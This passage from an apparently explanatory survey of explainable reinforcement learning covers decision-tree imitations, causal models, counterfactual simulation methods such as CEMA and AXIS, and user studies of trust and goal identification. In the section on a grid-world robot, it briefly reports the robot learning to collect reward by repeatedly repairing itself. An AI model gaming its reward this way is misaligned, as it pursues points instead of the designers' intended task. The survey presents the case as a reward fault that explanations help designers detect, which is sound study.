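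A large tree would give explanations too long to read, so the researchers limit the number of end points to the number of actions. The agent that balances a pole has only two actions, so its tree consists of a single test. Even so, these small trees predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did:

| Agent's task | Equations, best version | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
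| Driving up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Driving a taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Landing on the moon | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| Playing StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

Trees of unlimited size did only slightly better on most tasks and worse on StarCraft, at 86.0%. On the moon landing task, the small tree was hardly better than the equations.

To answer "why?", the program combines the tree with the graph:

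1. It follows the tree from the first test to the action and collects the variables that the tests use.
2. It takes the action's causal chain from the graph.
3. It keeps the variables that appear in both, and adds the rewards.

For the supply depot, the tree tests the number of the agent's units and the number of barracks. Only the number of units is on the depot's causal chain, so the answer gives that number and the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

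To answer a "why not?" question, the program looks for a small change that would have led the tree to the other action. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build more barracks. The tree's path to "build a supply depot" includes a test of whether the agent has more than two barracks. The program lowers the number to 1.99, just past the boundary, and the tree then chooses to build barracks. Since the number of barracks is also on the causal chain for building barracks, the program's explanation contrasts the actual number, 3, with 1.99.

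In other words, the agent already had three barracks, and would have built another if it had two or fewer. This is a much better contrastive answer than the first model gave to the same question, because it is about barracks and gives the number at which the choice would have changed.

### Actions that enable other actions

The rest of the new method comes from a study of how people explain such agents. Thirty people watched agents play StarCraft II, some with explanations and some without, and then explained new behaviour in their own words. Madumal and colleagues sorted the 240 explanations by content. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the situation, followed by things the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI wants barracks so that it can train soldiers for an attack.

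The psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the standard example, a storm leaves water on the road, which makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft, building barracks enables the agent to train soldiers, who can then destroy the enemy. The game may encourage such explanations because players construct most buildings to do something else later.

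A distal action is the later action that depends most on the present one. The researchers predict it by training a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, on the agent's past states and actions. The program includes the predicted action in its explanation only if that action is also on the present action's causal chain.

This check matters because the network learns from the order of events, and one action can regularly follow another without depending on it. The evidence that the present action enables the later one comes from the hand-drawn graph, so an error in the graph can make the explanation wrong.

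Suppose someone asks why the agent trained a soldier instead of building barracks. The first method's explanation is that having more units serves the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The new method's explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a soldier will enable it to attack, which serves the same goal.

Most people would find the part about attacking useful. The number is harder to justify, because in the worked example the agent has 10 units and the counterfactual value is 5, and nothing shows where 18 comes from. The word "optimal" is also misleading. A boundary in the tree is where the imitation switches from one action to another, and the agent might switch at a bad point. Calling the number optimal again implies that the action was a good idea, which is the fault the tree was meant to correct.

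### The test with 90 people

The researchers compared distal explanations, causal explanations and no explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each of the 90 participants saw all three scenarios, with a different condition in each, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and condition. Participants made four choices per scenario.

In the adversarial scenario, the agent played the usual game against an enemy. In the rescue scenario, it had to find a missing unit and fly it back to base. In both, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, the participant and the agent had to construct a series of buildings to produce an elite unit, and participants had to say what they would do next.

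| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

These are the percentages of correct answers. The published results also give 50% for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but the reported test statistics fit 53%.

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one (p < 0.001). In that scenario, people also gave distal explanations the highest possible rating more often (about 40% of ratings, compared with about 20% for causal explanations), and the difference was significant for all four qualities they rated. The only other significant difference in ratings was in the adversarial scenario, where people more often gave distal explanations the highest rating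 for sufficient detail.

Causal explanations did less well than in the first study. Their advantage over no explanation was significant only in the adversarial scenario, and only on one of two statistical tests. That test treats each person's four answers as if they came from different people. The other test gave p = 0.056.

Madumal and colleagues say they don't know why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative task. One likely reason is that people were asked to choose the most helpful action. Hearing what the agent is preparing to do helps greatly with that choice, and may come close to giving away the answer. That benefit is a good reason to use distal explanations in teamwork, but it isn't evidence that people understood why the agent had acted.

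The study also can't show whether the decision tree helped, because the distal explanations both took their reasons from the tree and mentioned a later action, while the causal explanations did neither. A comparison that added only the tree would have tested the reply to the criticism.

### How far does an imitation answer the criticism?

The tree partly resolves this, because the explanation now depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the rules of the game. No tree could predict the random agent's actions well, so that agent would no longer get the same explanation as the one that builds supply depots when its army is small.

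But when the program compares the tree with the causal chain, it discards any variable that the action doesn't go on to affect. The tree used the number of barracks to choose the supply depot, and the program left that number out because building a depot doesn't change it.

Suppose a decision tree imitates the kitchen robot, which puts milk in the bin when the milk is past its date and the owner is out. Putting the carton in the bin changes neither the date nor the owner's whereabouts, so this step would remove both reasons from the explanation and leave only the goal of a clear counter. Madumal and colleagues describe the step as filtering out causally irrelevant variables, but these variables are irrelevant only to what the action achieves, and the robot's choice depended on them.

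Without the filter, the explanation would still describe how the tree chooses an action, which may not be how the agent does. Suppose the owner is out every weekday and at home every weekend. A robot that checks the calendar would behave exactly like one that checks whether the owner is at home, and a tree using either test could imitate either robot perfectly. The explanation might be "because you were out" when the robot acted because it was a weekday.

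The trees' small size adds to the problem. Each tree has no more end points than there are actions, so if it covers every action, only one route leads to each. An agent might build supply depots for one reason early in the game and another later, but the tree would produce the same kind of explanation both times.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found that how often a simple copy matches a video-game agent's actions is not a reliable guide to how well the copy plays. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy matched its agent's actions 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched its agent only 54.7% of the time but played better than the agent. A high rate of agreement can therefore hide mistakes at the moments that matter, and a copy that plays well may choose its actions differently from the agent.

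*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar result for neural networks that predict numbers. Simple linear copies closely matched the networks' outputs but missed what made the networks more accurate. They predicted the real data less well than the networks did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A program can check some of the tree's claims on the agent. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) recommends using approximate methods to suggest explanations and then running the real model to see which hold. If the tree implies that the agent would have built barracks if it had had only two, the program can change that number in the recorded state, give the state to the agent's policy and see what it chooses. The equivalent test in the kitchen example is a Tuesday with the owner at home. Madumal and colleagues report how often the tree matched the agent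 in ordinary play, but not whether the agent would have switched actions at the boundaries given in the explanations.

Such a check can establish what the agent would have done, but not how it reached its decision. *Lifeworld Analysis* notes that a policy specifies only what an agent does in each state, so even a perfect copy of the policy would not explain how the agent does it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns robots that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. Observed behaviour is enough to assess behavioural faithfulness, but mechanistic faithfulness requires evidence that the steps in the explanation helped cause the action, which means intervening on the agent's internal computations.

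Zhang and colleagues accept this limit. They intend their graphs to match a policy's behaviour, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning. That is often enough for people who work with an agent, since they mainly need to know when it will do something else. A developer who wants to find out why training produced a bad habit may need to look inside the network.

The tree's reasons are the agent's own in one case, when the agent's policy is already a decision tree. Madumal and colleagues note that such a policy does not need to be imitated, and Saulières lists ten works that train agents as decision trees from the start. The tests on the path to an action then produce that action, so an explanation that reports all of them is faithful. The filter would still have to be dropped, because it would remove the owner's absence from this tree too.

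## Can the causal model be built without an expert drawing it?

Both methods that Madumal and colleagues proposed require a person to draw a causal graph before training. That was manageable for a simplified strategy game with nine variables. For driving on a busy road, nobody may know all the causal links, and one wrong link makes every explanation that uses it wrong.

Researchers have found three ways to avoid having an expert draw the causal graph. They can learn the graph from the agent's experience, model the calculation that produced the policy, or simulate altered versions of events without a graph to see when the agent's decision changes.

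### Learning the graph from experience

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the causal links from records of what the agent did and what happened next. A person still has to divide the world into variables, such as the number of barracks or the angle of a spacecraft, and define how the rewards depend on them.

The program treats the current state and the action as inputs, and the next state and any other outcomes, such as a crash, as outputs. Causes come before effects, so links can only run from inputs to outputs. The program tests each pair and adds a link if the two variables are still statistically related when all the other inputs are known:

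u → v if u and v are dependent, given every other input

Suppose a robot uses more battery on days when the floor is wet, but only because it drives further on those days. Once we know how far it drove, knowing whether the floor was wet doesn't help us predict battery use, so the program adds no link between the floor and the battery. If nobody recorded the distance, the program would wrongly add one.

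The program then trains a neural network for each output to predict it from its causes. These networks use attention, a technique that gives each input a weight in the prediction. Here the weights depend on the action:

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q))

The network learns a list of numbers kᵢ for each state variable and computes q from the action. The 1 in the denominator represents the action's own share, so all the weights add up to 1. The program counts a variable as a cause under that action if its weight exceeds a set threshold. This turns one learned graph into an action influence model. The method also works for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, which the hand-drawn models couldn't handle.

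To explain an action, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the most likely next few steps, using the agent's policy to choose the later actions.
2. It joins the causal links of those steps into one long graph.
3. It keeps the paths that lead to the rewards the person asked about.

In one test, an agent had 15 minutes to train as many soldiers as possible in StarCraft II. The program learned that building barracks requires a supply depot and that the number of depots limits the number of soldiers. It could therefore explain that the agent built a depot so that it could build barracks and have room for more soldiers.

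### Links the agent never tested

The same graph had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money. An expert would have drawn one, since any human player knows that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues say the agent hadn't tried building extra workers often enough for the data to show the effect.

In a simulated moon landing, the program found nothing that affected whether the craft came to rest. The researchers conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for the agent. This doesn't follow, because they also say that the agent's behaviour gave too few opportunities to discover the causes. In that case, the link would be missing whether or not the agent's policy depended on it.

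The method finds links accurately when it has enough data. In a small world designed to contain misleading correlations, it recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and attention without the statistical tests recovered 90.0%. In StarCraft II, explanations based on attention alone included the claim that the number of supply depots naturally grows over time.

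Yu and colleagues also used their model to train agents, which learned almost as well as agents trained with ordinary, unreadable models. They argue that explanations are more faithful when they come from the model the agent learned from. This is an advantage because any mistake in the model also shaped the agent. But the policy is still a separate neural network. The chain shows what an action leads to but not why the network chose it, so the objection that Madumal and colleagues raised against their own first method still applies. In the moon landing, the researchers fitted the model to an agent they had already trained, so the explanations lacked this advantage too.

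### Modelling the calculation behind the policy

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) build a causal model of the decision itself. Their method is for agents that calculate the best policy from a complete MDP. All the numbers in that calculation and the equations connecting them are available, so nobody has to draw or learn the causal links.

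They use two graphs. One covers state factors, which are the separate facts that make up a state, such as whether the owner is at home. Its links run from the factors to the state and from the state to the action. The policy stays fixed, so this graph shows what the same agent would have done if the facts had been different.

The other graph is for rewards, transition probabilities and the values of later states. It follows the standard equation for solving an MDP:

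V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state *s*, T is the transition probability, R is the reward, and the sum covers every possible next state *s′*. The agent chooses the action with the largest sum. The policy can change in this graph, so the graph shows what the agent would have chosen if its rewards or expectations had been different.

The state-factor graph lets the program test the agent's own policy instead of an imitation. The program can therefore determine whether the kitchen robot responds to the owner's absence or to the day of the week. A decision tree that copies the robot's behaviour may not show which one it is.

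### What counts as a cause

For both graphs, Nashed and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Let φ be the event to explain, such as the robot choosing the bin. Let X be the variables that may have caused it and *x* their actual values. X = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. **It happened.** X = *x* and φ are both true.
2. **It made a difference.** There are other values *x′* for X, and a set W of other variables with values *w*, such that:
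   - if X = *x′* and W = *w*, then φ is false;
   - if X = *x*, then φ stays true when any or all of the variables in W take their values from *w*, even if we hold any of the remaining variables at their actual values.
3. **Nothing in it is superfluous.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

A set that meets only the first two conditions is a weak cause. The set W, called the witness, allows the definition to include causes that make no difference by themselves but would in slightly different circumstances. The second part of condition 2 ensures that the change in X, not the change in W, prevents the event.

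Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, a longer version of the work, define the responsibility of a cause as:

ρ = 1 / (1 + number of variables in W)

A cause that makes a difference by itself has a responsibility of 1, and one that makes a difference only if another variable also changes has a responsibility of 1/2.

### One reward that flips the choice

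The kitchen robot has two actions. Its rewards, which are invented, are 5 points for a clear counter, a penalty of 3 for phoning, and a 10% chance of a penalty of 20 for wasting milk. Suppose we allow penalties of up to 25.

| What we change | Value of the bin | Value of phoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | Bin |
| Phone penalty from 3 to 1 | 3 | 4 | Phone |
| Waste penalty from 20 to 25 | 2.5 | 2 | Bin |
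| Phone penalty from 3 to 2.4 | 3 | 2.6 | Bin |
| Phone penalty to 2.4 and waste penalty to 25 | 2.5 | 2.6 | Phone |
| Clear counter from 5 to 10 | 8 | 7 | Bin |

The phone penalty is an actual cause with a responsibility of 1, because lowering it to 1 point is enough to make the robot phone. Changing the waste penalty alone can't change the choice. But if the phone penalty were 2.4, the robot would still use the bin at a waste penalty of 20 but would phone at 25, so the waste penalty is a cause with a responsibility of 1/2. The reward for a clear counter isn't a cause, because it adds the same amount to both actions.

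The penalty for phoning, which an action influence model would leave out, now tops the list. Reward decomposition also finds it, but doesn't test how much the penalty would have to change for the robot to phone.

The answer depends on the range of values we allow. If penalties could go up to 40, raising the waste penalty would lower the bin's value to 1, and this penalty would have a responsibility of 1 too. Readers of the explanation should therefore know what range was chosen by whoever set up the analysis.

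The table uses the full equation given above. The papers' equation for choosing an action, as printed, leaves out the immediate reward. With that equation, both actions would have the same value here, since nothing happens after the first step.

### Causes without a foil

The owner's question, "Why did you use the bin instead of phoning me?", has a foil, which is phoning. Nashed and colleagues encode both parts in φ, as "the robot chose the bin" and "the robot didn't choose to phone". If the robot always picks a single action, the first statement already implies the second, so the second adds nothing. The program counts anything that would have stopped the robot from using the bin.

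This matters when there are more than two actions. The program would list the date on the carton as a cause, although the date only explains why the robot didn't put the milk back in the fridge. An easy fix would be to count only changes that lead the robot to phone.

### Exact answers and their cost

The state-factor graph gives exact answers when the facts have a limited number of possible values. The reward graph is exact if the agent plans for a fixed number of steps, apart from the rounding needed to turn rewards and probabilities into a list of values to try. If the problem has no fixed end, the program ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps and removes circular links, so the answer is approximate.

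The calculation can be very slow. The main algorithm for state factors, MeanRESP, tries every set of facts with every possible witness and asks the policy what it would do each time. It then averages the responsibility scores. With F factors and D possible combinations of their values, the worst case grows as:

2²ᶠ × D

A small grid world in the paper has four factors and 972 combinations, which gives a worst case of about 249,000. With 20 factors, the first term alone is about a trillion. The program usually stops well before the worst case, and the 2025 version can test a random sample of changes instead of all of them.

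With sampling, responsibility scores come close to Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a program's output among its inputs. Responsibility gives less weight to situations that differ more from the real one, and it can score several facts together. Nashed and colleagues also applied MeanRESP to neural networks, so it can be used for agents that learned from reward.

The reward graph is harder to apply to such agents because it describes the result of a perfect calculation, which may differ from what the agent learned. In the grid world that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, one agent stopped below the treasure and never took it. A correct calculation would have sent the agent to the treasure, so the graph couldn't reproduce the action it was supposed to explain.

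Neither graph can explain the outcome of a chance event. If the owner turns out to want the old milk, which happens one time in ten, the robot can explain why it took the risk but not why the owner wanted the milk this time.

### A robot that kept repairing itself

In the grid world, a robot heads for one of four goals and breaks down if it goes too long without a repair. In one test it turned left instead of going straight to a goal worth 90 points. On the direct route it would have broken down before reaching the goal. The short time left before a breakdown had the highest responsibility, 0.85. The robot's position scored 0.68 and the type of ground 0.60.

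Another test revealed a fault in the rewards. When the robot lost 1 point for a repair, the rewards for two of the goals caused it to turn left, but when it gained 2 points for a repair, only one of them did. The robot had learned to collect points by repairing itself repeatedly, so the other goal no longer affected its choice. A designer could use this kind of change in the explanation to find a badly chosen reward.

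In the 2022 paper, Nashed and colleagues also tested their explanations on 189 people, who watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations for each. Four came from the causal method, and three from older methods that use rules of thumb. All had the form "The car did this because...". From most to least preferred, the order was:

1. causal explanations that cited facts about the current state or about future states (tied)
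2. the older method that cites facts about the current state
3. causal explanations that cited rewards or transition probabilities (tied)
4. the older method that cites rewards
5. the older method that cites probabilities

People preferred the causal version of each type of information. But they also preferred facts from the older method to causally selected rewards, so the type of information mattered as well as the method.

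The causal explanations could also include more information. In the published example, the older method's explanation is that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation adds that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred it simply because it was more informative, though the method is designed to find those two facts. The study measured preference and didn't test whether people understood the car better.

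### Simulating altered traffic

A car's decisions often depend on what other drivers do. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a structural causal model of a traffic scene would be too large and would need constant rebuilding. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can produce many plausible continuations of a situation.

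It builds on Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas's psychological theory of how people choose causes. According to the theory, we imagine many alternatives close to what really happened and pick the factors that correlate most strongly with the outcome.

Suppose an autonomous car moves to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA answers as follows:

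1. It rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 continuations. In some of them the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't.
3. It compares the average rewards in the two groups, such as travel time and comfort. The largest difference gives the car's aim.
4. It describes the other vehicles in simple terms, such as "slows down" or "turns right", and fits a formula that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. The features with the most weight give the outside causes.

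The passenger hears that changing lanes shortens the trip. If they ask why, they hear that the other car is slower and braking. For a question with a foil, such as "Why aren't you going straight?", CEMA compares simulations containing the foil with those containing the fact.

The comparison of rewards in step 3 can mislead, because the car chooses its action in response to the traffic. Suppose the car ahead is slow in half of the simulations. The autonomous car then changes lanes and takes 40 seconds, when staying in its lane would have taken 60. In the other half the road is clear, so it stays in its lane and takes 30 seconds. The averages are 40 seconds with a lane change and 30 without, so the lane change seems to add 10 seconds when it actually saved 20. When CEMA looks for aims, it reduces this risk by rewinding only to just before the lane change. By then the other car has slowed down,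 so the traffic varies less between simulations.

### Tests of CEMA

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenes: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a line of waiting cars. In all four, the causes it picked matched the experts' explanations. The experts had developed the car's planning software, and two of them also worked on CEMA, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

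CEMA also found the same main causes when the lane-change scene had up to 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. Very few simulations were enough to identify these causes, although more simulations made the result clearer. The causes changed little when the researchers made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour much less accurate.

Two surveys compared CEMA's explanations with ones that people wrote. In the first, 54 people explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a scale of 1 to 5. The explanations they saw for each scene were drawn from 5 by CEMA and the 25 best by people. Those written by people scored 0.16 lower on average, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. When the survey didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, those by people scored 0.22 lower, which was significant. The writers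 were ordinary people who had watched a short animation, so CEMA matched good amateur explanations.

People who had read the explanations trusted autonomous cars slightly more than people who hadn't. But the readers had seen both kinds of explanation, so the study can't show that CEMA's were responsible. Those who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, perhaps because people who already trust such cars like their explanations better.

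The researchers published HEADD, an extended collection of the explanations people wrote. It contains 1,308 explanations of 14 driving scenes, some with pedestrians or hidden vehicles. At least five other people judged each explanation's causal content and trustworthiness. Other researchers can use it to check whether their programs' explanations include the causes that people cite.

### What replaces the expert

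| | Learned graph | Model of the calculation | Simulated alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Named variables and varied experience | The agent's MDP, or only its policy for questions about state factors | A simulator that includes the agent, and a list of features |
| What the answer describes | How the action leads to reward | What would have changed the choice | What goes along with the choice in similar situations |
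| Main cost | Training beforehand | A search that grows very quickly with the number of variables | A set of simulations for each question |
| What the person gets | A chain of effects | A list of facts or rewards | Short sentences about aims and other agents |

All three methods still need a person to name the variables or features, so they remove only part of the expert's work. If nobody listed the owner's whereabouts as a variable, none of them could produce the explanation that the robot used the bin because the owner was out.

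Testing changes to the state factors gives the most faithful answers, because the program runs the agent's own policy on each changed state. CEMA comes close if its simulator runs the agent's own planning software, as it did in the driving tests. But CEMA reports features that correlate with the decision, so a feature that had no effect but often appears with the real cause could end up in the answer. The learned graph is the least faithful, because it describes the agent's world rather than its policy.

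CEMA is the easiest for an ordinary person to use, since it answers in short sentences and allows follow-up questions. But it is less convenient than it seems, because in the driving tests the researchers translated every question into code by hand.

### Letting a language model run the simulations

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which alternatives to simulate. In the paper's system, AXIS, the model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently, or look up what a vehicle was doing. It reads each result, drafts an explanation and chooses what to try next, for up to ten rounds.

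In the lane-change scene, the autonomous car stayed in its lane when one model removed the car that had cut in. It also stayed in its lane when the model kept the other car but prevented its manoeuvre. These experiments come close to the first part of Halpern and Pearl's second condition, and they avoid the problem with averages because each is a deliberate change to one thing.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with five language models. Another language model judged the explanations and used them to predict the car's goal and next action, choosing each from four options. The table compares explanations the models wrote from the driving data alone with those they wrote with AXIS.

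| Model | Goal, data alone | Goal, AXIS | Next action, data alone | Next action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge got 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions right. With AXIS, goal prediction improved for four of the models, but action prediction got worse for three. The percentages fit a test of 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers.

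The judge also rated AXIS's explanations as more correct for all five models. This comparison is unfair because Gyevnár and colleagues used the best-rated AXIS explanation from up to ten rounds, while each model working from the data alone had a single attempt. The judge's ratings may also differ from a passenger's. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details most people would find unnecessary.

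The models didn't always experiment sensibly. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests, then based its explanation on that result alone. A fixed procedure such as CEMA's avoids this, but it can't respond to an unexpected result by trying something new.

A different difficulty arises when the agent is a language model. Some methods build a structural causal model of how the agent picks each token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the agent has chosen "action 2" from a list, and we ask what it would have done if a lion had been approaching. A causal model of tokens makes "2" more likely in the new situation because the agent wrote "2" before. This prediction makes sense only if the second option on the list means much the same thing in both situations.

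## Do explanations help people understand an agent and trust it appropriately?

A passenger may like a car's explanation of a lane change and still be unable to predict what the car will do at the next junction. Whether an explanation seems to work therefore depends on what researchers measure, and different measures often give conflicting results.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
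|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people like the explanation | Whether they learned anything true from it |
| Self-rated understanding | Whether people feel informed | Whether they are right |
| Trust | Whether people are willing to rely on the agent | Whether the agent deserves it |
| Task prediction | Whether people can tell what the agent will do next | Whether they know why |
| Goal identification | Whether people can tell what the agent is trying to achieve | Whether they could predict a particular action |
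| Finding faults | Whether people notice bad decisions | Whether they would make good use of a sound agent |
| Joint performance | Whether a person and an agent do well together | How much the explanation contributed, unless another group works without it |

Researchers usually measure satisfaction, self-rated understanding and trust with questionnaires, which are easy to add to any study. But people may not know which explanations help them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) points out that someone might prefer a type of explanation even if it makes them more likely to misinterpret the AI. In one of the studies by Amitai and colleagues, just over half of the participants gave the lowest rank to the combination of explanations that had helped people most.

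Task prediction tests knowledge that people can use, but they can predict correctly without knowing the agent's reasons. If the kitchen robot acts according to the calendar but tells an owner who is out every weekday that it acted "because you were out", the owner will predict its weekday behavior correctly but be wrong about the cause.

Researchers can test whether people can find faults in an agent by planting some and counting how many of those faults people notice. They also need to count false alarms, because a person who objects to every decision will catch every bad one.

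### When is more trust better?

Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the agent is, so higher trust is a gain only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. If the kitchen robot often misreads dates, an owner who trusts it more will lose more fresh milk, so a good explanation of its decisions should lower the owner's trust.

To test for this, a study needs a sound agent and a faulty one side by side, each with and without explanations. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show why:

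| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the sound robot | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Trust in the faulty robot | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Explanation A raises trust in the sound robot by one point and explanation B by half a point, so a study with only that robot would favour A. But A raises trust in the faulty robot just as much, so it only persuades people to trust whichever robot they see. With B, people can tell the two apart, and they trust the sound robot 2 points more than the faulty one.

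Even a reliable agent makes some bad decisions, so it also helps to record whether people accept or overrule each one. They can go wrong by accepting a bad decision (over-reliance) or overruling a good one (under-reliance). An explanation that makes people accept more decisions, both good and bad, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and a single trust rating would not show this.

The planted fault should be one that an explanation could reveal. If the robot misreads a date, the explanation "the date had passed" accurately reports its belief but doesn't expose the mistake. "I read the date as 3 May" lets the owner compare that date with the one on the carton.

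Few studies of agents have used such a design. Winikoff, for instance, found that contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but both systems in the study behaved sensibly. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) come closer in *A Transparency Paradox?*. They varied how specific a self-driving car's explanations were and how accurately the car perceived the road, and looked at the effect on passengers. Passengers who feel less safe when the car perceives the road badly are responding correctly, even if a questionnaire would record this as a loss of trust.

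Research on advice systems shows why it matters to study cases where the system is wrong. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, treat an explanation's power to persuade as separate from its effect on understanding. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study of AI advice on skin conditions, in which a language model wrote the explanations. When the AI was wrong, the explanation often made people more confident in the wrong answer, even though the researchers had made some explanations poor on purpose. Trained clinicians were much harder to mislead.

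### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on participants' opinions of explanations. Explanations have different purposes and audiences, so one that helps a developer find a bug may not help a passenger who needs to know when to take the wheel. A high satisfaction score doesn't show that an explanation served its purpose, yet researchers often present it as proof of success. They also argue that ratings may depend heavily on who answers and how the researchers word the questions, which makes results hard to reproduce.

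They propose to measure actionability, the ability of an explanation to change what people do. Their example is a small grid world in which farmers grow crops, skeletons attack everyone, and a trained agent controls a soldier. For people who want to debug the soldier, they suggest these tasks:

- **Predict the next action.** Will the soldier go north, go south or attack? This is easy to check, but it may also be easy to guess. It says little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.
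- **Identify the goal.** Is the soldier protecting the farmer, hunting skeletons or trying to die? Researchers know the right answer because they chose the rewards, but they have to train a separate agent for each goal.
- **Identify the sub-goal.** Is the soldier heading for the nearest bridge? This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal really is.
- **Change the decision.** What would have to be different for the soldier to act otherwise? This is easy to verify by running the policy, though finding the smallest possible change can take a lot of computing.

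When people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how much the team achieves and how often its members get in each other's way, for example by attempting the same job. In both settings, researchers can also record how long people take as a rough sign of mental effort, though the times vary a lot for other reasons.

The choice of task also limits which explanations a study can test. An explanation that names the next action would give away the answer to a prediction question, and a counterfactual explanation would often do the same for "what would have to be different?" Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend a control group that sees no explanation, or only a description of the next action. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether participants scored well just because the question was easy.

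Some researchers want to keep using questionnaires to find out whether people like an explanation, because people won't use one they dislike, however well it works. Asking how confident people are also shows whether they know when they are right. Someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) use "objective" in another sense, for tests that involve no people. They class everything measured on people as subjective, including how often people correctly predict an agent's behaviour. One of their objective tests masks the features that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the agent then chooses a different action. They warn that relying too heavily on human judgement may favour persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

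Neither kind of test can replace the other. Masking the calendar would expose the kitchen robot's false explanation, which a prediction test would miss on weekdays. But masking wouldn't show whether the owner could use a true explanation.

### Four agents playing Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put one of these proposals into practice. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The agents differed only in their rewards:

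- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for each time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included the last goal because a developer may need to recognise an agent that has learned something no sensible player would do.

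One hundred people recruited online answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gives 400 answers per method. In each question, they saw a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
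|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video was the only method that beat guessing for all four goals. With the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People struggled most when two goals led to similar play. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered about a fifth of the time that it was trying to survive.

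People shown the reward forecast did better than guessing largely because of one goal. They recognised the agent that wanted to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

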